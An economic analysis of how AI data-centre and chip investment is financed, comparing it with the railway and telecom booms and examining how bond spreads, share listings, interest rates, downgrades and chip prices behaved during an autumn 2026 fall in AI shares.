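Hyperscaler capex has already passed the telecom peak, though it includes some capacity built abroad and some spending unrelated to AI. The high one-year estimate of $2.0 trillion, about 6% of US GDP, would come close to the railway peak.

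The railway boom is good evidence that private investors can put that much of a country's output into one technology within a few years. It also shows that investors can be bound to keep paying after their enthusiasm fades. They paid a small deposit for their shares and owed the rest in instalments, which companies called in as they built, so investment kept rising for two years after share prices began to fall in 1845. These payments drained savings from the rest of the economy and contributed to the financial crisis of 1847. By 1850 railway shares had lost more than half their peak value, and companies never built about a third of the mileage that Parliament had approved in the boom years.

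Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts and staged loans could have a similar effect today. Spending could keep rising for a year or two after investors turned against AI.

The telecom boom is a closer match in its financing, since it relied on bonds and supplier loans. It also shows how quickly investment can fall, as American telecom companies cut theirs by about half in the three years after 2000, although internet traffic kept growing. The telecom boom is a poor guide to how large an AI boom could become, because the whole industry was small compared with today's hyperscalers.

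During the Second World War, American defence spending, including soldiers' pay, rose to more than a third of output in three years. But the government raised taxes, rationed consumer goods, directed factories and held down the interest rate on its own debt. The comparison shows that labour and materials can move very quickly when the government decides they should, but it provides almost no evidence about what private investors would fund.

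### Which sources closed in the autumn of 2026

AI shares began to fall in October, as investors questioned what data centres would earn. By 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the S&P 500 was 8.2% below its October record (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026*, 2026). On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20% below its record close (The Korea Times, *Nasdaq, S&P 500 ease, but off lows of the day*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, then recovered 8.2% from its low of 20 November (AskTraders, *Nasdaq Gains on Monday but Wall Street Ends November Lower*). Even so, it and the S&P 500 had their worst November since 2008 (finanzen.at, *Stock Market Today, Nov. 30*, 2026).

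The fall was a useful test of the three-month estimate, because some sources of money closed while others stayed open.

Hyperscalers' own budgets barely changed. Fitzgerald found that the upper end of their combined 2026 spending plans fell by $5 billion because Microsoft expected late deliveries. Amazon said its 2027 capex would be "meaningfully more" than this year's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*.

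The bond market closed to the strongest borrowers and then reopened. After Alphabet's $25 billion sale on 6 August, no leading hyperscaler sold American bonds for nearly three months. On 29 October Microsoft offered $25 billion and received orders for $115 billion, Smith and colleagues report. Microsoft was an unusually attractive borrower because it has the highest possible credit rating and had not sold such bonds since 2017. But others followed, and hyperscalers raised $67 billion in about a week, according to 凤凰网.

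That week probably overstates how much the market can supply. Goldman thinks some companies were borrowing early for 2027, in case the market closed again. Oracle had just reassured investors that it would add only $10 billion of debt by 2030, and five days later it borrowed the full amount in one morning.

Weaker borrowers had a much harder time. CNA reports how far the spreads on different AI bonds widened in the three months to early December:

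| Borrower | Rise in spread | Extra yearly interest on $10 billion of new debt |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers (median) | 0.30 points | $30 million |
| Black Pearl, a data centre leased to Amazon | 0.61 points | $61 million |
| Data-centre projects (median) | 1.18 points | $118 million |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 2.90 points | $290 million |
| CoreWeave (median) | 5.57 points | $557 million |

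Black Pearl and Helios are similar assets with different tenants, so the difference between them is fair evidence that lenders care mostly about who pays the rent. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5%, and it plans to avoid unsecured borrowing through 2027. It expects to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, which is secured on Nvidia chips and should cover more than 90% of the related capex. CoreWeave can therefore still get secured loans even though it can no longer borrow unsecured on sensible terms.

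Even a well-rated data-centre landlord could fail to borrow as much as it wanted. QTS, which Blackstone owns, set out to borrow $800 million on 26 October and got about $300 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Some investors wanted a higher yield, which Blackstone refused to pay because it would have become a reference point for its other debt. Others already held too much QTS debt. The new loan was meant to replace bank debt, so construction didn't stop, but the banks kept a loan they had expected to pass on.

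Stock-market investors made the same kind of distinction. Anthropic raised more than it had planned in the middle of the fall. In the same weeks, the data-centre company DayOne paused a listing that could have raised $5 billion, and AirTrunk, another Blackstone company, put off a property listing in Singapore until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans*. Firmus Grid had abandoned an Australian listing in October. OpenAI's private round also stalled, though share prices weren't the only reason for the company's difficulties. It had already postponed a 2026 listing after the Hugging Face incident, WLRN reports.

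The autumn fall in share prices supports a low figure of roughly zero for project debt and unsecured borrowing in a bad quarter. It is weaker evidence for the low figures over one and three years, because shares had recovered much of their loss by the end of November. It also hardly affected hyperscalers' willingness to spend their own cash, which a year-long fall would reduce.

### What slows or reverses the flow

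Higher interest rates reduce how much lenders will advance against a given rent, but they reduce loans for buildings much more than loans for chips. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds was 4.94% at the end of November, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December and again in early 2027, according to The Korea Times. In the earlier example of a strong tenant with six-year chips, raising the interest rate from 6% to 8% cuts the maximum loan by 6%, from $26.6 billion to $25.0 billion. On 20 years of rent at Hyperion's interest rate, the same two-percentage-point rise cuts the loan by 14%.

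When AI companies borrow more, they may crowd out other borrowers, who would have to pay higher rates or give up their plans. Realtid reports that the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned in November that AI borrowing could compete with governments for capital. Several heavily indebted governments already face higher long-term rates, so they would notice even a small increase.

So far AI companies have mostly crowded out each other, and there is little sign yet that ordinary companies are suffering. In September BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that investors were bidding strongly for banks' and industrial companies' bonds but were cautious about AI bonds. By early November, according to Goldman, AI borrowers had to offer about 0.18 percentage points more yield than on their existing bonds, compared with less than 0.07 points for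 other companies.

In late October the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Broadcom and Meta because of their off-balance-sheet commitments, 凤凰网 reports. A lower outlook warns that a downgrade may follow. Goldman doubts that even a cut of several notches would shut the large companies out of the bond market, since most have ratings well above the lowest investment grade. A downgrade would probably hurt Broadcom more by weakening its guarantees than by limiting its access to the bond market. A lender that accepted Anthropic's chips because Broadcom guaranteed them would want more interest, or a second guarantor, if Broadcom's credit weakened.

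A downgrade does more harm to a single-site project. S&P cut the rating of Edged Compute's bonds in November after delays in power transmission pushed the opening of its Chicago data centre into 2028, according to CNA. The delay means the project needs financing for longer, and the downgrade makes new borrowing more expensive.

**Falling share prices** make it more expensive for labs to sell shares and leave suppliers with less to invest. Losses can also spread to lenders. The ECB said that debt now pays for so much AI infrastructure that a shift in stock market sentiment could spread to bonds, according to The Brussels Times. The autumn spreads suggest that this had already begun for weaker borrowers.

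Many winning candidates in the November elections had promised to limit data centres. Goldman's economists estimate that local moratoriums could affect about 45% of the capacity planned in the United States, although they expect any bans to be short. Lenders usually wait when they can't tell whether a site will get permission.

**Higher chip prices.** Money can also arrive faster than chips and power. Prices then rise, and part of the larger budget buys nothing extra:

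growth in computing = growth in spending ÷ growth in price

If a lab triples its training budget to $36 billion and the price of computing rises by half, it gets only twice as much computing. It would have to spend $54 billion to get three times as much.

Some AI hardware costs have already risen. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its $45.2 billion of third-quarter capex on short-lived equipment, and Business Today notes that this included higher memory and storage costs. Renewing customers now pay up to twice as much for Nvidia's older chips.

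Extra money pushes up chip prices most when all labs raise it at once. If total spending on AI chips rose by 50% in a year and factories could make only 20% more of them, the average price would rise by 25%. A lab that had raised 50% more money would get 20% more chips, and one that had raised nothing extra would get 20% fewer than before. Each lab therefore has reason to keep raising money even when most of the increase goes to suppliers. Higher prices eventually pay for new chip factories, but those take four to five years to build, which is longer than the three years considered here.
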